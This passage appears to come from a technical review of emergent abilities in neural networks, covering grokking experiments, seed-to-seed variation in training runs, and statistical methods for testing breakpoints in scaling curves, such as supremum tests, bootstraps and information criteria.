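Physicists use a stricter test for abrupt change: they compare systems of different sizes, because any finite system changes smoothly if measured finely enough. If there is a real transition, the change becomes sharper in larger systems, and the point where it occurs settles on a single value. In a smooth crossover, the change stays gradual however large the system becomes.

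Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this method to small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The task was modular addition of two numbers from 0 to p − 1, with sums that wrap around at p. The test has four ingredients:

- **Size.** The researchers used the prime number p, which sets how many different numbers the network has to handle. They kept the network itself the same.
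- **Control variable.** They varied f, the fraction of all p² possible sums that the network saw in training.
- **Order parameter.** This is a quantity that separates the two states of a system. They measured how the network's internal activity varied across sums outside the training set, and took the logarithm of the variance in the five strongest directions divided by the variance in all the others. A high value, m, means that a few directions dominate, as one would expect after the network has found a compact solution.
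- **Repeated seeds.** They trained 50 networks for each combination of p and f.

The main experiment used 13 primes p from 53 to 251 and 10 fractions f from 0.15 to 0.80, with 6,500 training runs in total. As p grew, the rise in m became sharper and concentrated around a similar value of f.

The researchers then calculated a Binder-like cumulant for each combination:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets mean an average over the 50 seeds. U is 2/3 if every seed gives the same m, and falls as the results spread out. At a real transition, curves of U against f for different sizes should cross near the same point. They did so at f ≈ 0.39, with no significant drift as p increased.

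The researchers next compared two formulas for how variation between seeds changes with p. For each p, they took the peak variance in m between seeds and multiplied it by the number of seeds. At a real transition, this value should keep growing as a power of p. In a smooth crossover, it should level off, which they modelled as proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), with b a constant. They compared the fits using AIC, a score that penalises both errors and extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the power law's score was 11.4 points lower.

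A follow-up experiment looked more closely at the region around the crossing.

| | Main experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Training runs | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| Crossing point | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC advantage of the power law | 11.4 | 16.8 |

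Both formulas have two free parameters, so the AIC difference depends only on how well they fit. Assuming each prime contributes one peak, the levelling-off formula's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the main experiment and about 16 times in the follow-up.

That is strong evidence against this formula, but it was the only smooth alternative tested. Because 1 − e^(−bp) can never grow faster than in proportion to p, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off would be a fairer comparison. Such curves are harder to tell apart here because the largest prime is only about 7.5 times the smallest. The network was also the same size throughout, so its limited capacity might change the result at much larger p.

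The experiments also leave the type of transition undecided. The order parameter changes without a gap in a continuous transition, while two distinct states can coexist in a first-order one, such as freezing. The lowest values of U pointed weakly towards a continuous transition in the main experiment, but towards a first-order one in the follow-up. Coexistence should produce two peaks in the distribution of results across seeds, but only one appeared.

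Bi and colleagues provide the best evidence here that a network's internal organisation can change abruptly along some axis. This evidence does not meet the criterion for a new mechanism, because their order parameter measures how concentrated the activity is, and they did not identify a computation or test the effect of removing it. Other researchers had already done both for modular addition, and their results make the jump look much more gradual.

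### Gradual progress beneath a sudden score

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles. For inputs a and b, it then gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c))

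where w is a frequency. Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. The network adds up terms for five "key frequencies", which reinforce each other at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. When the researchers removed the key frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly. This is a clear case of an identified mechanism that passes the removal test with a control.

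The mechanism began to form before the jump. The network was trained on 30% of the possible sums and soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data. The researchers tracked the mechanism before then by measuring the loss with only the key frequencies left in and the loss with only those frequencies taken out. Both changed steadily well before the jump.

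"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" concludes that the network first memorised the training sums and then gradually built a general mechanism for solving them. Test accuracy jumped only in a later clean-up phase, when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters, removed the memorised answers. The general mechanism therefore explains the ability, but the timing of the jump depended on this removal.

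This doesn't contradict the phase-transition study, because the two studies plot their results against different variables. Nanda and colleagues followed one network through training, while Bi and colleagues compared networks late in training that had seen different fractions of the sums. A mechanism can grow gradually in every successful run even if runs succeed only above a sharply defined fraction of the data.

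These measures are of limited use for predicting the jump, because researchers need to know what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network.

Progress can fail to show up even in continuous metrics. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the sparse parity problem. The input is a string of random bits, each 1 or −1, and the answer depends on whether a small hidden subset, for example three bits out of fifty, contains an even or odd number of −1s. A guess based on any other subset is right only half the time, even if it includes two of the three relevant bits. Partial knowledge therefore doesn't improve the guess, and both error and loss stay nearly flat for a long time before they fall suddenly.

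The evidence suggests that this pattern doesn't come from the network searching at random until it gets lucky. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first attempt, yet none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended much more on the network's initial parameters than on the order of the training examples. Barak and colleagues proved for simplified networks that training gradually strengthens the response to the relevant bits throughout the flat period. A break in log-probability is therefore compatible with steady progress inside the network.

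In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) found something similar in modular addition with p = 31. They chose the period from 4,500 to 12,000 training updates in advance, then trained 20 new networks. In every run, training accuracy stayed at 100% and training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to over 90%.

They also fitted a separate output layer to the network's internal features, using only the training sums and without changing the network. This new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen sums more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The features therefore already contained most of what was needed, but the network's own output layer could not yet use it. These were tiny networks with an unusual training rule, so the length of the delay may not carry over to language models. But the same check would be possible on any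 model whose internal activity researchers can access. If a new output layer performs well using the features of a smaller model that itself scores at chance, the jump came at least partly from changes in the output layer.

### Breaks caused by a change of recipe

A real break may also have little to do with scale if the developer changed the training data or method between models. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B, a Meta model, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. They attribute this to more training text and better filtering. Plotted against model size, those two models would show ability falling as size rises thirteenfold. If the larger of two models had the better data instead, the plot would show a jump that a reader could easily attribute to size.

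Ablation cannot show whether scale or better data caused the break. Better data might well lead a network to form a new mechanism, and removing that mechanism would eliminate the gain, just as it would if size had been responsible. To tell the two apart, researchers have to train models of different sizes on the same recipe, as Du and colleagues did, or train one size on both the old and new recipes.

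## The case that the jump is chance between training runs

Training every model on the same recipe removes differences in data and method, but chance can still make one run turn out better than another. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that these chance differences produce breakpoints. In their account, runs of the same size can split into a group that fails and a group that succeeds. The share that succeeds rises gradually with model size, even though individual curves jump.

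### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks. In the counting task, a network receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. The researchers trained these networks on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. For the addition task, they trained networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers of 40 digits. At each size, they trained 250 networks to count and 200 to add, changing only the random seed. They varied size by changing the number of layers and, separately, the number of attention heads per layer.

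At many sizes, the exact-match scores for addition formed a low cluster and a high cluster. The most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, while the mean rose more gradually. The share of runs that scored above 20% also rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs, apart from an abrupt change between two and three layers.

The mode, or most common score, can rise much more than the mean. Suppose failing runs score 0% and successful runs score 90%. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60%, the mean rises from 36% to 54%, but the mode jumps from 0% to 90%. A researcher who trains only one network per size will usually get the most common score, so the curve will probably show a jump.

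Zhao and colleagues also drew conventional curves, each with one run per model size and a single seed number. On the counting task, one seed number gave a sharp jump and another gave a nearly straight rise. The same seed number produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes, so sharing it doesn't make the points on a curve comparable.

A changing chance of success between training runs can explain why a curve falls and then recovers, which a fixed pass mark cannot. When the researchers widened the counting networks without adding layers, mean accuracy dropped before it rose again. The average among runs that scored above 50% kept improving, and only the share of such runs fell and recovered.

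### Are there really two groups?

Exact match could have created the two groups by itself. On a 40-digit answer, a network with 90% accuracy per digit would score about 1%, and one with 99.9% would score about 96%. Zhao and colleagues therefore re-scored the runs with a continuous measure:

error = average, over all test answers, of the highest loss on any token in the answer

The measure used the worst token because errors were rare, and an average over all tokens would have hidden the failures. The addition runs still formed clusters. The counting runs separated less clearly. Even in the setting with the strongest split, the failing runs formed a wide hump rather than a sharp second peak.

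A histogram can seem to have two peaks by accident. The standard check is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Plot the share of runs that score at or below each value. If the scores have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If they have two, the curve is steep, then flat across the gap, then steep again.
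2. Find the single-peaked curve that fits best. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the two curves.
3. Draw many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, where all values in a range are equally likely, and calculate the dip of each. The p-value is the share of these dips that are at least as large as the observed one.

Comparing the scores with a uniform distribution makes the dip test cautious, because in large samples the uniform is the single-peaked distribution hardest to distinguish from one with several peaks. If half the runs scored exactly 0% and half exactly 100%, the dip would be 0.25, its highest possible value. If only 5% scored 0% and the rest scored 100%, the dip would be 0.025, so the test can easily miss a small failing group.

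Raw dips from samples of different sizes are not comparable, because random dips shrink as the sample grows. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) correct for this in *Z-Dip* by subtracting the average random dip and dividing by the standard deviation of the random dips. They also warn that trivial irregularities can make the result significant in very large samples, but that is hardly a concern with 80 or 200 training runs.

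### Language models and grammar

Zhao and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training many copies from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and then continued training the whole network. The training data mixed news text with questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They report 80 reinitialisations for each mix, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

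When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter runs scored near 0% on the exam. At 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score for random guessing. When the share of MMLU questions was above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher. For the 10% mix, the distribution of exam loss across runs also had more than one peak (dip test, p < 0.001). The distribution of training loss had only one, so poor training overall does not explain the failing runs.

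A score near 0% is much worse than guessing, so the failing runs were not answering in the multiple-choice format. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned the format, which is a narrower skill than knowing the answers.

With the 10% mix, all of the larger model's runs scored around 25% or higher. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size. But the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

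Their grammar experiment gives a clearer example of runs that differ in kind. They trained small networks from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog that can't swim will bark." The English rule moves the main auxiliary verb, which gives "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, giving "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules fit all the questions in the training data, but only the English rule gives the right questions on the test. A network that consistently follows the English rule scores about 100%, and one that follows the simpler rule scores about 0%.

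The training data also contained statements for the network to copy, and some of these had a structure that favours the English rule. When their share reached 10%, the mean test score jumped from near zero to about 80%. Individual runs, 80 per setting, scored either about 0% or between 80% and 100%.

Size had a different effect here. With the share at 90%, the scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70%, but most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but for some seeds it was the wrong rule.

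### Why the result cuts against both camps

If pass/fail scoring alone produced the jumps, runs of the same size should form one group on a continuous measure such as loss. They form separate clusters, which suggests that some runs have learned something that others have not.

An ability may also become learnable at a smaller model size than the one where its curve jumps. In the addition experiments, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers or two attention heads, which Zhao and colleagues call the minimum capacity for the task. These runs appeared abruptly as a separate group, rather than gradually pulling away from the others. Success became the most common result only at a larger size, so a curve with one run per size would tend to place the jump at too large a size.

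The minimum capacity is itself a breakpoint, which fits the idea that a new mechanism becomes possible at a certain size. On the counting task, one-layer networks did almost perfectly on the sequence lengths they had trained on, but none could handle longer sequences at any width.

A jump can also depend on both chance and mechanism. Baherwani and colleagues found that some smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters succeeded, as did all ten at 410 million. The researchers attribute the higher success rate to larger models learning the necessary attention patterns earlier on average. If they are right, a run succeeds when it learns these patterns before training stops, and some failing runs might succeed with more training.

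### What one run per size would show

Suppose a training run has a 20% chance of success for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. The chance rises by the same amount at each step, so it has no breakpoint. A researcher trains one model of each size, and the runs are independent.

| Curve | Small, medium, large | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clean jump at the medium size | fail, succeed, succeed | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32% |
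| Clean jump at the large size | fail, fail, succeed | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32% |
| Reversal: a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded | four possible orders | 20% |
| No change | all fail or all succeed | 16% |

The researcher sees a clean jump 64% of the time. If two teams repeat the experiment and both find a clean jump, they will disagree about its location half the time.

Repeated seeds can reveal the gradual rise, but it takes a lot of them to measure it accurately. To estimate a chance p to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the usual approximation for the number of runs is

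n = (1.96 / 0.10)² × p × (1 − p)

This gives 62 runs when p is 20% or 80%, and 97 when p is 50%. Since the researcher doesn't know p in advance, the safe plan is 97 runs at each size, or 291 in total. With 80 runs, the margin of error at 50% is about 11 points, and with ten runs it is about 31 points. Baherwani and colleagues found ten successes out of ten at their two largest sizes, but even that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

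Ten seeds are enough to answer a rougher question, such as whether the chance of success is closer to 20% or 80%. If it is 20%, the probability that five or more of the ten runs succeed is only about 3%, and if it is 80%, the probability that fewer than five succeed is less than 1%.

The jump in GPT-3's addition results could plausibly be due to chance. If each of the six smallest models had had a 20% chance of learning to add, there would still have been about a 26% chance that all six failed. The curve therefore doesn't show that models of those sizes were unable to learn addition, though it also gives no evidence that they could.

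### Do larger models split in this way?

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had already reported splits between seeds. Results on two language tasks had two peaks, and the runs in one peak did little better than always giving the most common answer. But that experiment varied only the further training of an existing model, and there is much less evidence about training large models from scratch.

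Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial parameters. Schaeffer and Koyejo, who had made the case for the threshold explanation, were among the co-authors. The final scores varied little between seeds:

| Benchmark | Mean score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
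| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 70.1% | 0.1 points |
| MMLU | 25.9% | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 4.1% | 0.5 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.9% | 1.8 points |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 78.8% | 2.0 points |

These figures make a large, even split unlikely. If half the runs were in each group, the gap between the groups would be about twice the standard deviation, or only one point on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that results can fluctuate even at larger scales, but most of the fluctuations are small.

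However, the ten models may have stopped training before a split could appear. After 210 billion tokens, all of them still scored close to chance on MMLU. Madaan and colleagues then trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU performance jumped at around 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous metric. With only one run, they could not tell whether other seeds would have jumped at the same point, or at all.

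The broadest test of ordinary pre-training also found mostly stable scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Only two runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were at 410 million parameters and had sudden spikes in the training loss. This check can detect an isolated failure, but if half the runs at a given size failed, every run would be only about one standard deviation from the average and the check would flag none of them.

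Stable averages can also hide differences between seeds on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two seeds chose the same answers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and found agreement of only about 0.5 by the end of training. Baherwani and colleagues found large differences between seeds at the same five sizes because they tracked single test items. On the copying task, they also found that one model could master different examples at different times. A benchmark that averages over many items could therefore rise smoothly even if each item switched from wrong to right at a random moment.

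A similar contrast appears at 3 billion parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short first phase of training on artificial data helps a language model. Across three seeds, the average benchmark score of models trained without this phase varied by only 0.5 points. But the measured effect of the phase on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have given the wrong sign.

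*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that changing the random seed or the order of the training data can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters. A shift of that size could create or hide a small improvement, but it couldn't explain GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80%.

Whole training runs can fail too. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), five of eight seeds of an ordinary recipe reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity measures average prediction error, so lower is better. A developer could notice such a failure from the training loss alone, unlike the failures in the Qwen experiment.

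The random seed may matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions differ between seeds. Late in training, predictions from different seeds became more alike again in larger models but not in smaller ones. The agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones, so a rarely used skill might still depend on the seed even if the model's overall predictions are stable.

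This evidence doesn't show whether chance causes jumps in the largest models. The clearest splits come from networks that train in a few hours on a single graphics processor, or from models that share nearly all their starting parameters because researchers reinitialised only the last layers. Reinitialising only those layers could understate the role of chance, since much of what a run might fail to learn is already in place. It could also overstate that role, because randomising the last layers damages a working model in a way that ordinary training does not.

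Cost is the main obstacle to a direct test. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pre-training, used one seed per configuration and used its computing budget to tune the training settings instead, and it cites several other recent studies that did the same. Too few seeds can also limit smaller experiments. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) found that small models trained to imitate larger ones sometimes collapsed, but three to six seeds per condition were not enough to establish how often.

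Even a large public suite has few seeds per size. *DataDecide* (2025) trained 1,050 models, with three seeds for each combination of 25 data recipes and 14 sizes. Using all those runs on a single recipe would have given 75 seeds per size, still short of the 97 needed to measure a 50% chance of success to within ten points.

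## Writing the explanations as rival statistical models

To compare the explanations on the same data, a researcher needs a formula for each one that gives the probability of any set of scores. In the formulas below, x is the base-10 logarithm of scale, so it rises by 1 when scale grows tenfold. The logistic function, logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1.

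| Model | Latent score | Reported accuracy | Estimated from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | a + bx | logistic(latent score) | a, b |
| Threshold | a + bx | Φ(latent score / s), or logistic(latent score)^L | a, b |
| Breakpoint | a + bx + δ × [x > x*] + γ × max(0, x − x*) | same rule as the model it competes with | a, b, δ, γ, x* |
| Seed mixture | a + bx in successful runs | π(x) × S(x) + (1 − π(x)) × F, on average | a, b, F, and the two constants in π(x) |

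In the breakpoint model, [x > x*] is 1 above the scale x* and 0 below it, so the score shifts by δ at x* and its slope changes by γ. On a multiple-choice test, every statistical model also needs a floor for guessing, such as 25% for four options.

The smooth and threshold models have the same latent score, and accuracy alone cannot separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show why. They place 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

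score = logistic(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. Multiplying every α by some number and dividing every C and D by the same number leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. A latent score that improves slowly under a steep rule can thus produce the same accuracies as one that improves quickly under a gentle rule.

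The researcher can test the threshold model only if they measure the steepness separately. For greedy decoding, s is the standard deviation of the margins across items, which the researcher can calculate from the logits. For exact match, L is the number of tokens in the answer. If the researcher instead adjusts s until the curve fits, the threshold model becomes the same as the smooth model.

In the seed mixture, π(x) = logistic(c + dx) is the chance that a run succeeds, S(x) is the accuracy of successful runs and F is the accuracy of failing ones. This model has to be fitted to individual runs. For a run with k correct answers out of m, it gives the probability

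π × Bin(k; m, S) + (1 − π) × Bin(k; m, F)

where Bin(k; m, p) is the binomial probability of k successes in m tries. Suppose half the runs score 90% and half score 0%. The mean is 45%, and a smooth model could match that mean perfectly. But the mixture makes a single run with a score of 45% practically impossible, while the smooth model makes it typical.

### Why the number of runs matters most

All of these models need a description of the noise, and a fair comparison gives them the same one. A common choice is

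log-odds of a correct answer = θ(x) + run effect + item effect + prompt effect

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and θ(x) is the model's prediction on that scale. The three effects are random: each run, item and prompt gets its own number from a bell curve centred on zero. A hard item has a negative effect, for example, and so does a training run with an unlucky seed. Given these numbers, each answer is right or wrong like the toss of a weighted coin.

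Item and prompt effects mostly cancel when a researcher compares model sizes, because every model is tested on the same items and prompts. The run effect doesn't cancel, and adding questions can't average it out, because it shifts all of one model's answers together.

Suppose a model's true average accuracy is 50% and seeds vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Leaving out differences between items, the total error is as follows:

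| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 2,000 items | 2,000 | 5.1 points |
| 1 run, 20,000 items | 20,000 | 5.0 points |
| 4 runs, 500 items each | 2,000 | 2.7 points |

Ten times as many questions barely help, while spreading the same number of answers over four runs nearly halves the error. In general, m answers from one run are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent answers, where ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the run. Here ρ is 1%, so 2,000 answers are worth only about 95 independent ones, and no number of questions can raise that above 100.

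The GPT-3 addition results contain 16,000 answers but come from only eight training runs, so the sample size for a claim about scale is eight. Estimating how much scores vary from run to run requires training the same model with several random seeds. Experiments of this kind by Madaan and colleagues suggest a variation of 0.1 to 2 points on ordinary benchmarks, but it may be much larger near a jump.

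### Why an ordinary significance test fails

The usual way to test for a break is to fit the data with and without one, double the gain in log-likelihood, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution. With one extra parameter, a result above 3.84 would occur 5% of the time if there were no break. This comparison is valid in large samples if the researcher fixed the position of the break before seeing the data.

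The chi-squared result fails when the researcher also estimates the position of the break, x*, because it assumes that every parameter still has a meaning when there is no effect. If there is no break, δ and γ are zero and every value of x* gives the same curve, so x* has no meaning. Statisticians call this Davies's problem, after Robert Davies, who analysed it in 1977 and 1987. *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) extended the results to linear models in which the amount of noise is unknown.

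If there is no real break, the fitting procedure picks the place where noise looks most like one. With ten independent places to look, at least one would pass a 5% test by luck 40% of the time. Neighbouring positions on a curve share most of their data, so the inflation in the false-positive rate is smaller than this, but still serious.

Ho and colleagues measured how often a search of this kind gives a false alarm. They simulated capability scores that rose at a constant rate, fitted two joined lines with an estimated breakpoint, and counted an acceleration if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor. They found false accelerations in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

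Hansen (1992) reviews the shortcuts economists use to choose where to test for a break. Testing at the midpoint of the data is valid but can easily miss a break elsewhere. Choosing the position from a plot of the data invalidates the chi-squared comparison. Choosing a known event, such as the oil shock of 1974, has the same problem if economists remember the event because growth slowed after it. Similarly, a researcher who sees a possible break at 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 curve can test for it in another family of models, but can't use the same curve to confirm it.

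### Testing for a break at an unknown scale

The supremum test accepts that the researcher will search and raises the bar accordingly. Richard Quandt proposed the idea in 1960, and Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large the result must be:

1. List the possible positions of the break, leaving out those near the ends, where one side would have too little data. A common choice is to leave out 15% at each end.
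2. Calculate the ordinary test statistic for a break at each position.
3. Take the largest.
4. Compare it with critical values that allow for the search.

Andrews (2003) recalculated these values in a correction with the same title. At the 5% level they are:

| Positions searched | One parameter may change | Two parameters may change |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 30% of the data | 6.97 | 9.80 |
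| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

Searching the middle 70% more than doubles the evidence needed for a change in one parameter.

These numbers show how much searching for a break raises the critical value, but they are not reliable for a scaling curve. They assume a large sample, and Hansen (2012) notes in *Structural Breaks* that they also require strictly stationary explanatory variables, whose statistical behaviour stays the same along the data. Log scale does not meet this requirement because it rises steadily from one end of the data to the other.

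A large result doesn't prove an abrupt change either, since a gradual drift in the slope can also produce one. A small result is weak evidence against a break. According to the manual for Stata, a statistics program, supremum tests have much less power than tests that average over all positions. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, derived tests with the highest weighted average power in large samples.

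For a short curve, a parametric bootstrap is safer because it replaces the general table with simulations of the actual experiment:

1. Fit the model without a break, including its noise.
2. Use it to simulate a new set of scores, with the same model sizes and the same numbers of runs and items.
3. Search the simulated scores for a break exactly as in the real data, and record the largest test statistic.
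4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times.
5. Count the simulations with a statistic at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

If 30 simulations match or exceed the real result, the p-value is 3.1%. The simulations must include the run effect, or ordinary differences between seeds will look like breaks. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) recommend a variant called the wild bootstrap in *Testing Parameter Stability*. They found that the published critical values performed poorly when explanatory variables changed slowly or the noise was uneven, but their method worked well in a wide range of simulations.

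Another approach is to add a fixed penalty for each break and choose the curve with the lowest sum of misfit and penalties. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used this method to find the steps in a model's written reasoning that changed its chance of reaching its final answer. They first simulated series with no change and set the penalty so that only 2% of those series produced a false break. They then required at least a 95% probability that the change exceeded ten percentage points.

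The second condition is useful because a large enough experiment can detect a break too small to matter. To apply the method to a scaling curve, researchers would need to set the penalty using simulated curves that rise smoothly. If they used flat curves, the penalty might be too low, and an ordinary rise could then count as a break.

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for every possible position of the break instead of a single best one. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla, 2025) presents a method that assigns each position a prior probability, multiplies it by the likelihood of the data given a break there, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the results for four gaps between models are 5%, 10%, 60% and 25%. A 90% credible set adds gaps, starting with the most probable, until their total is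 at least 90%, so it contains the last three.

Those figures hold only if a break exists. To test whether one does, the researcher can include "no break" as another possibility. Suppose there are seven gaps with equal prior probability, and a break in one of them makes the data 14 times as likely as no break does, while a break in any other gap makes the data practically impossible. Averaged over the seven gaps, the evidence for a break is only 2 to 1. The averaging automatically corrects for searching several gaps, although the result also depends on the prior for the size of the break.

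### Information criteria and fair rivals

Information criteria such as AIC are a quicker way to compare models, and lower scores are better. In the formulas below, k is the number of parameters, ln(Lik) is the model's maximum log-likelihood, and n is the sample size.

- **AIC** = 2k − 2 ln(Lik) estimates how well the model would predict new data from the same source.
- **AICc** = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1) corrects AIC for small samples.
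- **BIC** = k ln(n) − 2 ln(Lik) approximates a Bayesian comparison, and its penalty grows with the sample.

For a claim about scale, the n in BIC should be the number of runs. With the eight GPT-3 runs, the BIC penalty is 2.1 points per parameter. Treating all 16,000 answers as independent would raise the penalty to 9.7, but it would inflate the log-likelihoods by far more.

The table shows the criteria for four statistical models of the GPT-3 addition scores. The fits use the log-odds of the eight scores and treat them as equally precise. This is a rough approximation, because the smallest GPT-3 model got only three sums right. Each parameter count includes one for the noise, and the criteria omit a constant shared by all four statistical models.

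| Model of the log-odds | Parameters | Squared error | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 5.96 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 |
| Gentle curve (adds an x² term) | 4 | 1.66 | −4.6 | −4.3 | 8.7 |
| One change of slope | 5 | 1.02 | −6.5 | −6.1 | 23.5 |
| One change of slope and level | 6 | 0.36 | −12.8 | −12.3 | 71.2 |

The model with a change of slope has an AIC about 10 points lower than the straight line, but the gentle curve, which has no break, is already 8 points lower. Most of the apparent evidence for a change of slope is therefore evidence that the trend is not straight. The rival models need comparable flexibility for this reason. A researcher who gives the breakpoint model five parameters and the smooth model three has mainly tested whether the trend is straight. The AIC comparison for grokking has a related weakness, because Bi and colleagues tested only one smooth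 formula.

The model in the last row, which changes both slope and level, has the lowest AIC and BIC by a wide margin, but its second segment passes exactly through the only two points above the break. Its AICc is by far the highest, because the small-sample correction alone adds 84 points when k is 6 and n is 8. The ranking depends on the criterion, so a researcher who chose the criterion after seeing this table could support either side. AIC and BIC also count x* as one ordinary parameter, which understates how much freedom searching for it adds.

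Comparing models requires care even with a large sample. Ho and colleagues compared their logistic formula with a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. Both versions had 253 parameters, and AIC and BIC each favored the logistic one by about 18 points. But the two did about equally well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fitting. One possible reason is that the 1,324 scores came from only 179 models, so they contained less independent information than AIC and BIC assume.

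### A formula that can bend or break

Instead of choosing between a curve and a corner, a researcher can use a formula that covers both. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed one from astrophysics. With one break, it is

y = a + b × N^(−c₀) × (1 + (N/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is a measure such as error or loss, N is scale itself rather than its logarithm, and a is the limit that y approaches at very large scale. Well below the scale d, the last factor is close to 1, and y − a falls as N^(−c₀). Well above d, it falls as N^(−(c₀ + c₁)). On a plot with logarithmic axes, these are two straight lines with different slopes.

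The parameter f controls how sharply the slope changes. The slope goes from 10% to 90% of its total change as scale grows by a factor of 81^f, which is 81 if f = 1, 3 if f = 0.25 and 1.6 if f = 0.1. As f approaches zero, the formula becomes a breakpoint model with a sudden change of slope. Neighbouring models in a suite often differ about twofold in size, so any f below about 0.15 would look like a sharp corner.

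The GPT-3 addition scores fit this pattern well if y is the negative logarithm of accuracy. If errors are independent, the length of the answer multiplies y by a constant, which doesn't change the shape of the curve on logarithmic axes. Among the six smallest models, y falls roughly as N^(−0.08), then as N^(−0.97) between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters and N^(−0.93) between 13 and 175 billion. One sharp change of slope near 6.7 billion describes all eight scores, whereas the log-odds seemed to need a change of level too. The scale used for the scores can therefore determine whether a break looks like a jump or a bend. Squared errors on different scales are not comparable, so a researcher comparing statistical models built on different scales has to calculate how probable each makes the original counts of correct answers.

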